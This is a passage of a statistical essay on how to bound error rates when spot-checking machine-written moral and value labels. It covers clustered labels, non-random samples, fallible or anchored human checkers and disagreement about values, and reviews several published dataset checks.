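Every bound so far assumes that each item had a known chance of selection and that finding one wrong label doesn't make the next checked label more likely to be wrong. Checks of moral datasets often break one or both assumptions. A model may attach several values to a single scenario, so one misreading can make several labels wrong, and teams sometimes check the items that are easiest to find. Linked errors loosen the bound by an amount that a team can estimate, but a sample that isn't random gives no valid bound for the dataset unless the team adds assumptions about the items nobody checked.

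### Several labels on one scenario

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives an example from DailyDilemmas in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing has six value labels, including honesty, courage and love, and staying silent has three: self, independence and privacy. If the model that wrote the labels misunderstood Emma's situation, that one mistake probably made several of the nine labels wrong.

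Labels can also come in pairs. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses one fixed prompt to ask a model for the core value behind each of two options in a dilemma. The prompt tells the model to identify the second value "independently", but the model gives both values in one answer, and if it mixes up the options, both labels are wrong.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such links with the *design effect*, the factor by which they inflate the variance of the estimated error rate:

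$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

Here $m$ is the number of checked labels per scenario, and $r$ is the correlation between errors on the same scenario. This correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the labels on a scenario are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of checked labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

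With seven labels per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.2, so checking 200 labels gives about as much information as checking 91 independent ones. If the sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 3.2% instead of 1.5%. A correlation of 0.2 also means that if 3% of all labels are wrong and one label on a scenario is known to be wrong, each of the other six has a 22% chance of being wrong.

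When the checked sample contains no errors, dividing by the design effect only approximates the bound, because the bound depends on the probability of finding no errors, not on the variance. The approximation is conservative. If error rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a bound of 2.4%. The least favourable pattern, in which errors occur in groups of two or three, gives 3.2%.

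A team rarely knows the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, offers some comparable figures from tests of language models whose questions come in groups. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same question in several languages. Miller computed the standard error of a model's score with and without allowing for the groups. Squaring the ratio of the two gives the design effect, and the formula above then gives a rough correlation, as if all groups were the same size:

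| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. These correlations concern whether a model answers correctly, not whether a label is right, so they show only that 0.2 is a reasonable guess.

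### Counting scenarios instead of labels

A team that doesn't want to guess the correlation between labels can count scenarios instead, treating a scenario as wrong if any of its labels is wrong. If the team checks 29 scenarios with seven labels each (203 labels) and finds no errors, it can conclude that at most 9.8% of scenarios contain an error. If every scenario has the same number of labels, the share of wrong labels can't be higher than the share of scenarios with an error, so 9.8% also bounds the label error rate. This bound allows for the worst case, in which all the labels in a scenario are wrong together. It is more than six times the 1.5% the team would get by treating the labels as independent.

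The better remedy is to spread the same number of checks over more scenarios. Here is the upper bound after 200 clean labels, using the design effect:

| Scenarios and labels checked on each | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, 1 label | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 scenarios, 2 labels | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50 scenarios, 4 labels | 2.4% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
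| About 29 scenarios, 7 labels | 3.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% |

Checking one label per scenario means reading 200 scenarios instead of 29, which may take several times as long. Checking two labels on each of 100 scenarios looks like a good compromise unless the errors are very strongly linked. If scenarios have different numbers of labels, the team also has to weight the results, because a label is less likely to be selected if its scenario has many labels.

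Klie and colleagues give similar advice for other kinds of annotation. They recommend sampling at least whole sentences when annotators mark names within sentences, and at least whole images when annotators draw boxes around objects.

### When the links don't matter

Whether a dataset with linked labels needs a correction depends on how the team draws the sample. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that clustering is "in essence a design problem". If a team lists every label in a finished dataset and has a computer pick 200 at random, the ordinary bound of 1.5% holds even if the errors cluster. The team needs the correction when it draws scenarios and then checks several labels on each.

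Suppose a model wrote a dataset by filling in hundreds of templates with different names and places. If a team checks 200 items built from only ten randomly chosen templates, it may have little more than ten independent observations. Ten observations with no errors give an upper bound of 25.9% on the error rate, while 200 error-free items drawn at random from the whole list give a bound of 1.5%.

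Labels produced with the same prompt are not independent. A random sample of them still bounds their error rate, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do with a reworded prompt, because the labels come from only one prompt.

### When the checkers find errors in clusters

Once a sample contains errors, the team can see how they are spread across scenarios. Suppose the checkers find ten wrong labels among the 203 on 29 scenarios, an observed rate of 4.9%. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points if the ten errors are on ten different scenarios, but about 3.7 points if seven are on one scenario and three on another.

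Resampling by scenario gives an upper bound on the error rate. A computer draws 29 scenarios from the sample with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the error rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these error rates is the upper bound, which is 6.9% when the errors are spread over ten scenarios and 11.8% when they are all in two.

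The 6.9% bound is too low, since the exact formula gives 8.2% for ten errors among 203 independent labels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that ordinary resampling gives intervals that miss the true value too often. Miller's method, which corrects the standard error for groups, had the same problem when the tests were small. Like the Wald interval, both methods give an upper bound of 0% when the sample contains no errors.

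Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model instead. It gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and estimates how much these rates vary. The model can handle a sample without errors, but such a sample contains almost no information about how strongly errors cluster, so the result depends heavily on the prior. When the sample has no errors, counting scenarios is simpler and easier to defend.

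*Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether models refer people to professional help, uses groups as its unit. The researchers rephrased each item from two questionnaires on depression and anxiety five times, averaged the results within each of 42 symptom groups, and based their statistics on the 42 averages. This method adapts to whatever correlation is present within groups. If the prompts within a group behaved independently, the group averages would vary less and the standard error would shrink. The method is therefore less conservative than the researchers suggest when they say it assumes a correlation of 1.0 within groups. It is a good default when there are dozens of groups and the results vary.

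### Samples that are not random

No such correction exists for a sample that someone picked by hand or for convenience. If a team checks the first 100 rows of a file sorted into topics of 80 items each, it sees two topics and learns nothing about the others. A team that deliberately oversamples difficult items can still weight the results, because it knows each item's chance of selection. Klie and colleagues also warn against estimating an error rate from items that error-detection software has flagged. Checking those items finds mistakes efficiently, but they are not typical of the dataset.

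The main check in *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) selected dilemmas by their similarity to Reddit posts. The researchers had GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas and list the values at stake for everyone involved. They kept 80 dilemmas on each of 17 topics, 1,360 in all, with 301 different values. To test whether the dilemmas were realistic, they took 30 posts from a Reddit forum for controversial personal conflicts. Software retrieved the three most similar dilemmas for each post, and the researchers judged whether these 90 really were similar to the posts.

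This is a sensible way to find out whether the dataset contains dilemmas like those on Reddit. It doesn't measure how many value labels are wrong, because the raters judged the stories, not the labels. A dilemma unlike any of the 30 posts also had no chance of being selected. Putting 90 error-free items into the formula would give an upper bound of 3.3%, but that wouldn't be a valid bound on the label error rate.

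The later published version describes the check in more detail. The 30 posts were a random sample of "suitable" ones, a term the paper doesn't define. In the worked example, a father's wife wants him to give up his regular Dungeons & Dragons game. One rater found two of the three retrieved dilemmas similar and the other found one, so both recorded that the post had at least one match.

The paper reports a precision of 81.8%, a recall of 90.0% and a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 52.6% for the check. Precision and recall normally compare predictions with correct answers, but here they seem to compare the two raters with each other. All three figures fit a table of 30 posts in which both raters found a match for 18, only one did for six, and neither did for six. They would fit a table of the 90 dilemmas equally well if the proportions were the same.

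The posts were a random sample, although the dilemmas were not. If the table does describe posts, 18 of the 30 matched, so we can be 95% confident that at least 43% of suitable Reddit posts have a similar dilemma in the dataset.

Another test in the paper checks the labels more directly. For five posts with closely matching dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues used software to search the readers' comments for the listed values or related words, and found 60% of them. The other 40% are not necessarily errors, since a value can be at stake without anyone mentioning it. A mention also doesn't prove that a label is right. Because the five posts were chosen for their close match, the 60% figure can't be taken as an estimate for the whole dataset.

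A random check would have taken about the same effort. Drawing five dilemmas at random from each topic gives a sample of 85. If every label in that sample were right, at most 3.5% of all the dilemmas would contain a wrong label.

### The first ten of every sixty

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of whether AI agents act safely. GPT-5.4 wrote 100 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, such as ignoring an order to stop. Another model scored the scenarios, and a filter kept 60 per category. Two people then rated the first ten of each 60, in the order the filter left them, for whether the risk label fitted, whether the scenario was realistic, and whether the agent's tools suited the task. The rated scenarios came from the right set, but they may not be a random sample of it.

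A judgment counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3 out of 5. Of the 320 judgments, 307 passed, and the two people agreed on 147 of the 160 scenarios. Each of the 13 disagreements includes exactly one failing judgment, which accounts for all 13 failures, so the two people never failed the same scenario. The failure rate in the sample is 0% if a scenario counts as a failure only when both people fail it, and 8.1% if one person is enough.

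If people had checked a random sample of ten scenarios per category, finding no failures among the 160 would limit the failures in the full 960 to 16, or 1.7%. The actual sample doesn't justify that limit. If the order follows the filter's scores, people saw the ten best scenarios in each category, and the other 50 are probably worse. The paper doesn't explain the order, so readers can't tell whether the bias is small.

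Without any assumption about the other 800 scenarios, we can say only that between 13 and 813 of the 960 (1.4% to 85%) would fail with at least one of two such raters. Assuming a failure rate for them is more useful. If the unchecked scenarios fail twice as often as the checked ones, the overall rate is 14.9%, and if they fail three times as often, it is 21.7%. A sample that favours good items can also reveal a bad dataset. If half of the top-ranked scenarios had failed, that would have been enough to show that the rest needed work, even without a random sample.

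### What a paper needs to report

To judge whether a bound applies, a reader needs to know which list the team sampled from (the *sampling frame*), how it drew the sample, and whether it drew labels or whole scenarios. Miller recommends printing the number of groups next to the number of questions, and a team reporting a spot check could likewise print the number of scenarios next to the number of labels.

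The paper should also state whether filtering came before or after the check. Suppose a team checks 100 random candidates and finds no errors, which gives a bound of 3.0%, and then filters out 40% of the pool. If the filter removed only correct items, all the errors would be in the remaining 60%, and the bound would rise to 5.0%. A good filter would lower the error rate, but the team can't tell from the earlier check whether this one did.

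All of this fits into two sentences:

> After all filtering, we used a random number generator to draw 100 of the 1,360 released dilemmas. Checkers judged two randomly chosen value labels on each, 200 in total.

Jia and colleagues report all these details in an appendix, including the order in which they took the scenarios. But a reader who saw only the 95.9% pass rate would have no reason to doubt that it applied to the whole benchmark.

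## What if the human checkers make mistakes?

The bounds also assume that the checkers' verdicts are correct. But checkers approve some wrong labels, which makes a dataset look better than it is, and reject some right ones, which makes it look worse. Checking more items fixes neither problem. A team can correct for both if it knows how often its checkers make each mistake, but it usually has to estimate those rates from a small test, which adds uncertainty.

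### From rejections to errors

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong labels that the checker rejects, and *specificity* is the share of right labels that the checker approves. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the share that the checkers reject is, on average,

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term is the wrong labels they catch, and the second is the right labels they reject by mistake.

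Suppose the checkers catch 70% of wrong labels and never reject a right one. If they approve all 100 labels in a sample, the upper bound on the rejection rate $q$ is 2.95%. The rejection rate is 70% of the error rate, so the upper bound on the error rate is 2.95% / 0.7, or 4.2%.

| Sensitivity | Bound after 100 approvals | Approvals needed to rule out 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 59 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 66 |
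| 70% | 4.2% | 85 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 119 |
| 30% | 9.8% | 199 |

Checkers who wrongly reject 5% of right labels will report about 5% errors in a perfect dataset. If they also catch only 70% of wrong labels, and 5% of the labels are wrong, they will reject about 8.3% of the sample, and more than half of those rejections will be mistakes. Their rejection rate will be higher than the true error rate when the true rate is below about 14%, and lower when it is above that.

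Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

If these checkers reject eight labels out of 100, correcting for their mistakes lowers the estimated error rate from 8% to (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 4.6%. The upper bound falls only from 14.0% to 13.8%, because dividing by 0.65 increases the sampling error.

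If the checkers reject only three of the 100 labels, the formula gives an impossible error rate of −3.1%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the observed rate. In a small sample, it can also happen by chance. If every label is right and checkers wrongly reject 5% of right labels on average, they will reject three or fewer out of 100 about a quarter of the time.

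A team that doesn't know its checkers' specificity can still report a safe upper bound by assuming it is 100%. This counts every rejection as a real error, so false rejections can only make the bound too high. Sensitivity has no such safe value, because a checker who approves everything without reading it will report no errors, however many there are.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure the checkers' sensitivity by mixing labels it knows to be wrong into the items and counting how many the checkers reject. It can measure specificity by mixing in labels it knows to be right and counting how many they accept. The checkers must not know which items are planted, and the team leaves those items out when it calculates the dataset's error rate.

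Suppose the checkers approve all 100 real labels and catch 14 of 20 planted errors. Their observed sensitivity is 70%, but their true sensitivity could plausibly be much lower. To have 95% confidence in the final bound, the team can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the bounds on the rejection rate and the sensitivity. The rejection rate is then at most 3.6% and the sensitivity at least 45.7%, so the error rate is at most 7.9%, compared with 4.2% if the team treated the 70% as exact. If the checkers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the bound would be 6.0%. If they caught all 20 of 20, it would be 4.4%.

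Guo used planted controls in an audit of image labels. One annotator judged 41% of the labels on 143 images to be wrong, with an interval of 33% to 48%. Among the controls, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no right ones. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to 57% and widened the interval to 40% to 90%. The controls probably included only about 14 right labels, too few to establish that the annotator never rejects one. Someone who rejects 10% of right labels would approve 14 in a row 23% of the time, and a 10% rejection rate would lower the corrected estimate to about 50%.

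In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the validation data. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Many published intervals leave this uncertainty out. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat sensitivity and specificity as known. It adds that Rogan and Gladen's own interval accounts for their uncertainty but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

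Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the model's real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures and made some of them wrong. People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to recognise.

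A team that planted only misspellings would estimate a sensitivity of 82% and a bound of 3.6% for 100 clean items, but the bound should be 9.5% if the model's real errors were conceptual. For moral labels, replacing "Benevolence" with "Power" is probably too easy to catch, while replacing it with "Universalism" is closer to a mistake a model would make. The best planted errors are real ones that an earlier careful review found in the same model's output.

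Beck and colleagues also tested whether features of the task affect how carefully people check. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect made no clear difference to how people judged the next seven, which suggests that planting a few errors won't make checkers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of checkers didn't help either. Asking people to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one led them to reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. A team that asks its checkers to replace each label they reject may therefore lower their sensitivity.

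### Several checkers per item

If three people each check the same 100 items and approve them all, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.0%. It would be 1.0% if they had approved 300 separate items. Extra verdicts on the same items can make each judgment more reliable, but they don't increase the sample size.

How much they help depends on how the team combines them. Suppose that each checker is right 90% of the time, on right and wrong labels alike, and that their mistakes are independent:

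| When the team rejects a label | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker rejects it (no others judge it) | 90% | 10% |
| At least two of three reject it | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| At least one of three rejects it | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| All three reject it | 72.9% | 0.1% |

A majority of three checkers is right 97% of the time. Requiring all three to approve a label catches almost every error, but it also rejects 27% of the correct labels.

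A team that can collect 300 verdicts can have one person judge each of 300 items, or three people judge each of 100. If the checkers miss errors but almost never reject correct labels, judging more items gives a tighter bound on the error rate. For example, if each checker catches 70% of wrong labels and never rejects a correct one, finding no errors in 300 items with one checker each gives a bound of 1.4%, compared with 3.8% for finding none in 100 items by majority vote.

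Three checkers per item are better when false rejections are common and the team can't correct for them. Suppose every label is right and each checker wrongly rejects 10%. With one checker per item, the team will reject about 30 of the 300 labels, which gives an upper bound of 13% on the error rate. With a majority vote of three, it will reject about three of the 100, which gives a bound of 7.6%. If the team knows the checkers' error rates exactly, checking more items with one checker each is again better. At a true error rate of 5%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points with 300 items and 2.8 points with 100.

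A compromise is to have one person judge every item and send only the rejected labels to two more people, who don't know the first verdict. A label counts as an error if at least one of them also rejects it. With checkers who are right 90% of the time, this reduces the share of correct labels counted as errors from 10% to 1.9%, while the share of wrong labels caught falls only from 90% to 89%. For 300 items with a true error rate of 5%, the method takes about 84 extra verdicts.

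Researchers who compare two models against human ratings must also choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated such comparisons and found that extra ratings per item were more useful for two of the three measures, while extra items were more useful for the third.

The choice of checkers also matters. One strict person who checks all 300 items will raise the rejection rate throughout, and adding items won't average that out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more raters are needed when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

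### When checkers share a blind spot

Majority voting helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time because 90% of the items are easy and everyone gets the other 10% wrong. The majority is then also right 90% of the time, however many people vote.

A majority does worse than one person on some items. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, each person had about a 31% chance of catching a conceptual error. At that rate, a majority of three would catch 23% of them and a majority of five 18%. A majority can also do worse when the label is right. Only 21% of people accepted one correct emissions figure, and recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two accounting methods. A majority of three would accept it 11% of the time. These percentages come from only a few tables, but the arithmetic applies to any item that most people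 get wrong.

Errors may depend more on the item than on the person checking it. Chew and colleagues studied annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that differences between items contributed about six times as much variance as stable differences between annotators. Adding similar checkers does little to reduce errors that come from the item. A clearer guide or a checker with different training may help.

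Shared mistakes also undermine the Dawid-Skene method (1979), a popular way to estimate sensitivity without planted errors. It uses the pattern of agreement among annotators to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a version of it to more than 250,000 human annotations of whether texts express moral foundations such as care or loyalty. They estimated that the average annotator missed 52.7% of the foundations present in a text and reported 10.1% of those that were absent.

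If those rates are right, one such annotator who couldn't see the labels would disagree with more than half of a correct set of "loyalty" labels. For labels that say loyalty is absent, the same annotator would miss about half of the errors. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on what the label says as well as on who checks it. The method also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If nearly everyone overlooks the same moral point, the method will probably mark it as absent.

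### Should checkers see the machine label first?

In many spot checks, people see the machine label and judge whether it is right. They could instead label the item without seeing the machine's label, and the two labels could then be compared. Showing the label is quicker, but it can pull people's judgment towards the model's answer, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

Some teams have found little difference between checking a model's labels and labeling blind, without seeing them. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had a model label Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities. Two annotators first corrected the labels on 40 texts and agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When they labeled blind, agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels. The paper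 doesn't give the agreement rate for blind labeling, and two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a substantial effect from seeing the labels.

Seeing a machine's labels can make human checkers much more likely to accept them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people marked the themes of quotes from community conversations, with five people judging each quote. A majority of the five chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. If a spot check counted the unchosen themes as errors, showing checkers the suggestions would lower the apparent error rate from 60% to less than 20% with no change in the machine's labels.

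The suggestions also made the checkers look more reliable. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. GPT-4's score against the human majority also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between checkers who have all seen the same machine label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

Seeing a model's suggestions can also sway experts. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to interview transcripts. They chose 44% of the model's topics when they worked without its suggestions and 71% when they could see them. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

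None of these experiments used moral labels. The closest evidence comes from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT, which in some groups was a recommendation with no argument, much like a label. Of those advised to push, 77% judged pushing right, compared with 23% of those advised against it.

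About 77% of people agreed with the advice, whichever answer it recommended. If checkers treated labels the same way, they would approve 77% of right labels and reject 23% of wrong ones. They would also reject 23% of right labels, so the rejection rate would be the same whether all the labels were right or all were wrong. Sensitivity plus specificity would then equal 1, and the denominator in Rogan and Gladen's formula would be zero.

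That is close to a worst case. The researchers chose this dilemma because an earlier study had found a large effect, and they included only the 1,269 participants who could later recall the advice and its source. They had no group without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people. People probably hold firmer views about returning a lost wallet. But moral datasets contain many dilemmas, and a check needs independent verdicts most on those items.

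Blind labeling has its own weakness, because people overlook things. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, some of the 60% may have been themes that the annotators missed in a long list. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used both methods in turn. Its annotators labeled attributes of speakers, such as being vegetarian, and saw the model's answer only after recording their own. The model's answer sometimes revealed attributes they had missed.

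For moral labels, the team should keep each checker's first verdict and record any change separately, because the final verdict alone doesn't show whether the checker noticed a mistake or gave in to the model. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after reading a model's counterargument.

### When people disagree about values

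Sensitivity and specificity assume that each label is either right or wrong, but two careful people can read the same text differently.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans, who rated how strongly posts from X expressed each of 19 values. For a post that says not all disabilities are visible, the annotators agreed that it expresses concern for everyone's welfare and doesn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expresses humility. Across all posts, the average correlation between two people's rankings of the values was 0.20, even though everyone had completed training and passed a test.

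That correlation exaggerates the disagreement. Most ratings were zero, and if two people each see one value in a post but pick different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. On the original scale of 0 to 6, a typical rating differed from the average of the other annotators' ratings by 1.1 points. The gap was 1.6 for humility and 0.4 for personal security.

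Some of the differences were related to the annotators' own values. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly annotators held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Carelessness wouldn't produce that pattern, but a correction for careless mistakes would treat it as noise.

Chew and colleagues propose a way to test which kind of disagreement a task has. People judge each other's labels, and a statistical model separates the effects of the item, the labeler, the judge, and the particular pairing of labeler and judge. If the item matters most, it is reasonable to assume that there is a single right answer and that people sometimes slip. If certain pairs consistently accept each other's labels, they probably share an interpretation that others don't. Chew and colleagues expect many tasks to show both patterns.

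One response is to model the disagreement. Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 extra questions, chosen because people answer them differently, and used the answers to predict that person's ratings. The predictions correlated at 0.33 with the person's ratings, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the consensus and 0.17 for GPT-4o without extra training. Under this approach a dataset has no single error rate, so it suits a system that adapts to individual users better than it suits a benchmark with one answer key.

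The other response is to restrict the claim to a named population. The reference judgment could be, for example, the verdict most US adults would give after reading a particular guide. A label is then wrong if most of those people would reject it, and the formulas apply again. A checker who disagrees with the majority gives a misleading indication of the majority's verdict, but isn't mistaken about the item.

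Checking labels against majority opinion requires a random sample of people as well as of items, and contested items need a lot of people. If 70% of the population accepts a label, a majority of three randomly chosen people will reject it 22% of the time. With 15 people, that falls to 5%. If only 55% accept it, a majority of three will reject it 43% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

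For most moral benchmarks, naming the population seems the better choice. Planted errors still help, but they mostly measure how well checkers catch mistakes that nearly everyone in the population would reject. The bound applies only to that population. Epstein and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, and people's values affected what they saw in a post. Checkers from another country could therefore find a different error rate in the same labels without making any mistakes.

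## What have published checks of moral and value labels ruled out?

Published checks of machine-made value labels range from 20 items to about 22,000. The smallest cannot rule out error rates above 30%, while the largest estimates the rate to within about half a percentage point. But even a large check can sample the wrong population, count the wrong unit or use a question that is too easy. The four checks of machine labels below are in order of size, and each has a different weakness. A fifth check, of labels written by people, shows that 100 items can be enough when the labels are bad.

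The bounds and intervals come from applying the exact method to the published counts. They take the checkers' verdicts as correct.

### Twenty workplace scenarios

Mittal and colleagues generated 1,050 workplace scenarios by machine, 50 for each of 21 organisational values, and had two annotators check 20 of them. One annotator rejected the assigned value in three scenarios and the other in four. Three rejections in 20 give an upper bound of 34% on the error rate and a two-sided interval of 3% to 38%. Four give an upper bound of 40% and an interval of 6% to 44%. The check therefore can't distinguish a set with one wrong label in 30 from a set with one in three.

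Even if both annotators had approved all 20 items, the check could only have bounded the error rate at 13.9%. The 20 scenarios also couldn't cover all 21 values, so at least one value went unchecked.

The question was also fairly lenient. Annotators judged whether the assigned value was relevant to the scenario's central decision, and their instructions said other values might be relevant too. But the team had told the model to write each scenario about only one value, because it wanted examples that separated the values. A scenario that is equally about privacy, loyalty and honesty would pass the check under any of the three labels. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

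They also filtered the data after the check. For each scenario, a model wrote one response that followed the value and one that violated it, and the team kept only the pairs that a second model judged correct. For one of the three models they studied, they kept 190 of the 1,050 pairs, so on average only about four of the 20 checked scenarios would remain.

Mittal and colleagues used these scenarios to build a baseline for their main method, and to test whether pushing a model towards one value also changed how it handled the others. Wrong labels could distort both comparisons. The main results depend on a different set of machine labels, a model's judgments of whether each response complied with each value. Two annotators labelled 248 of the same cases. The machine label conflicted with one annotator's in 48 cases and with the other's in 46. It conflicted with both in 18 cases (7%) and with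 at least one in 76 (31%). These percentages don't bound the error rate for the full test of 800 scenarios, because the 248 cases come from only 15 scenarios, which the team picked partly because its methods scored differently on them.

### Eighty conversations from a different pool

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines which values Anthropic's Claude expresses to users. Claude itself labeled 308,210 conversations with the values its responses showed, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". Six people reviewed the labels on 80 conversations, and the paper reports that the labels matched human judgment in "98.8% ± 3.3%" of cases.

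Taken literally, that interval runs from 95.5% to 102.1%. The margin appears to be half the width of a Wilson interval, placed around the observed 98.8% even though a Wilson interval is not centred on the observed proportion. For 79 correct out of 80, it runs from 93.3% to 99.8%, and half its width is 3.3 points. All five margins in the paper's validation appendix fit this explanation. The mistake makes the labels look better than the sample can show, because the printed interval allows an error rate of at most 4.5%, while the correct one allows up to 6.7%. The exact one-sided bound is 5.8%.

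The other labels matched human judgment less often. The labels for values that users stated matched in 75 of the 80 conversations, which bounds their error rate at 12.7%. The response type, which records whether Claude supported, resisted or reframed the user's values, matched in 72, for a bound of 17.3%. Only 3.0% of the full set of conversations had the label "strong resistance", so a sample of 80 would typically include two or three, far too few for a useful bound. The paper still uses these rare cases to draw conclusions about which values Claude defends under pressure.

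The errors in response type were also systematic. The reviewers found that the labelling model chose "strong support" too often when a user had asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post. Such errors inflate one category, and a larger dataset doesn't average them out.

A list could also count as a match even if one of its values was doubtful. Claude's responses showed about four values per conversation. Reviewers thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the machine's list covered them and whether its written reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation. The 5.8% is therefore a bound on the share of unacceptable lists, and the share of wrong individual values could be higher or lower.

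The bigger problem is that the 80 conversations were ones users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers used these because, to protect privacy, nobody on the team could read the 308,210 conversations in the study. The bound therefore covers only feedback conversations. People may send feedback when an answer is unusually good or bad, and such conversations could be easier or harder to label than ordinary ones. Asking randomly chosen users for permission to read one conversation might give a better sample, although it would miss users who refused.

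Anthropic's follow-up study, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), is even larger. Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, producing about 105 million labels. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), Anthropic reviewed the method by hand and tested it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translation test can show whether the labels change with the language, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes in all eight. Bounding the error rate requires the size of the manual review and the number of errors it found, and neither article gives these figures.

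An overall accuracy figure would also mean little for labels of this kind. If a conversation expresses four of the 339 values, a labeller that marks every value absent is 98.8% accurate (335 of 339). A useful check would report separate error rates for values marked present and values marked absent.

### Two hundred scenarios or 700 options

Wang and colleagues came closer to a textbook design. Their dataset, Value Conflict Dilemma, covers four pairs of opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each scenario with two to five options and labelled each option with the preference it reflects. Wang and colleagues report that annotators, who could see these labels, confirmed 98.29% of them in a random sample of 200 scenarios.

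The bound depends on the number of options, which the paper doesn't state. Two hundred scenarios with two to five options each have 400 to 1,000 options in total, so a rejection rate of 1.71% means 7 to 17 rejected labels. An average of 3.5 options per scenario would give 700 options, and 12 rejections out of 700 is 1.71%.

If errors on the same scenario were independent, 12 rejections in 700 would give an upper bound of 2.8% on the error rate. If the labels on a scenario were always right or wrong together, the sample would be equivalent to only 200 independent labels, and the bound would be about 4.1%. Either way, the check rules out an error rate of 5% for individual options, provided the annotators notice wrong labels. If they caught only 70% of them, the two bounds would rise to 3.9% and 5.9%.

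The error rates are higher for whole scenarios. In the worst case, the 12 rejected labels were all on different scenarios, so 6% of the sampled scenarios had a rejected label and the upper bound for the dataset is 9.5%. Depending on the number of options, this worst-case bound could be between 6.5% and 12.5%.

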